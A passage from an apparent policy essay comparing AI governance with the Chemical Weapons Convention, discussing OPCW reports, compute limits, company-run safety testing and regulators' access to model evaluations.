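These measures have the same weakness as other supervision of AI services. A company can report a suspicious query only if the query passes through its computers. If a chemist downloads an open tool and runs it privately, there may be no vendor to persuade and no log to examine.

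*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) explains that the group considered only scientific and technical questions and left political ones to the Director-General and the member states. The lack of proposed duties therefore does not mean that the group rejected them, and any member could propose stronger rules without contradicting the report.

AI also shows the limits of regulating chemicals by list. According to the report, thousands of possible chemicals related to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls, and AI might find ways to make listed agents from unlisted ingredients. The Convention's criminal ban on weapons is the best answer to this problem because it also covers unlisted chemicals. The group also recommended that the OPCW explore using the same AI methods to find dangerous chemicals and ways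 of making them before others do.

A limit on training compute has no such general rule behind it unless the treaty also bans a dangerous result. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better training methods will make any fixed limit obsolete, so they would have experts revise it often, using broad tests of ability. If a new model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators could lower the limit. This would keep the limit closer to the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, though Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that the tests are imprecise and would need a large safety margin.

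The report also shows that the OPCW can't efficiently find inconsistencies in industry declarations, such as exports that do not match the buyer's declared imports, because it lacks structured data. About 90 member states submit declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some printed or handwritten, which staff must type in. The documents arrive in six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The group recommended an AI system to read the declarations, with experts checking its output. An AI treaty that required new chip registers every 90 days would need a common digital format from the start.

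### Companies that police themselves

AI companies already do some of the work that a treaty body might do. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) cites an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, who would design tests of what Claude models can do in these fields and respond when users' questions become more dangerous. Applicants needed at least five years of experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. Sofi compares these employees to treaty inspectors, except that they answer to a company's management and have no duty to share their findings with the OPCW.

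Sofi argues that competition will weaken such voluntary arrangements. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The company reasoned that a pause by one developer does little good if its competitors continue. Sofi cites the Centre for the Governance of AI's response that a company that believes this should push for regulation of all developers. The same reasoning supports a treaty, because a national rule does not bind foreign competitors.

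He proposes that developers be required to submit their tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He is right that the OPCW cannot demand these tests from a company in San Francisco, but it cannot demand production figures from a chemical company there either. It receives those figures only because a treaty and a US statute require them, and no treaty or US statute does the same for AI tests.

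Expertise is a harder problem, since a regulator that cannot judge a test must rely on the company's account of it. AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has worked with CAISI, so at least in that area Sofi goes too far in saying that governments have no specialists who match the companies' in technical depth. The claim is more accurate for the OPCW, whose advisers called AI expertise "critical" and urged it to hire data scientists and software engineers. Hotchkiss and Mousannif say this recruitment is partly meant to reduce dependence on outsiders. Chemical regulators also learned from industry, and they coped partly because they could inspect plants and analyse samples themselves. An AI regulator would need similar access to models, and salaries high enough to attract people from the companies it oversees.

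Sofi's April 2026 description of governments as lacking access to companies' tests is now partly out of date. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, but it has no duty to share the results with the OPCW. Governments might also hesitate to share them, because a detailed account of how a model could help make a nerve agent could help someone make one, and the OPCW has 193 member states. National institutes could keep the dangerous details and give the OPCW a summary, under confidentiality rules like those that protect chemical companies' secrets.

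A government can require the tests without an AI treaty. Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges each party to take the measures necessary to ensure that toxic chemicals are used only for peaceful purposes. A party could reasonably treat a rule for AI models that help design or make such chemicals as one of those measures, although the Convention does not clearly require such a rule.
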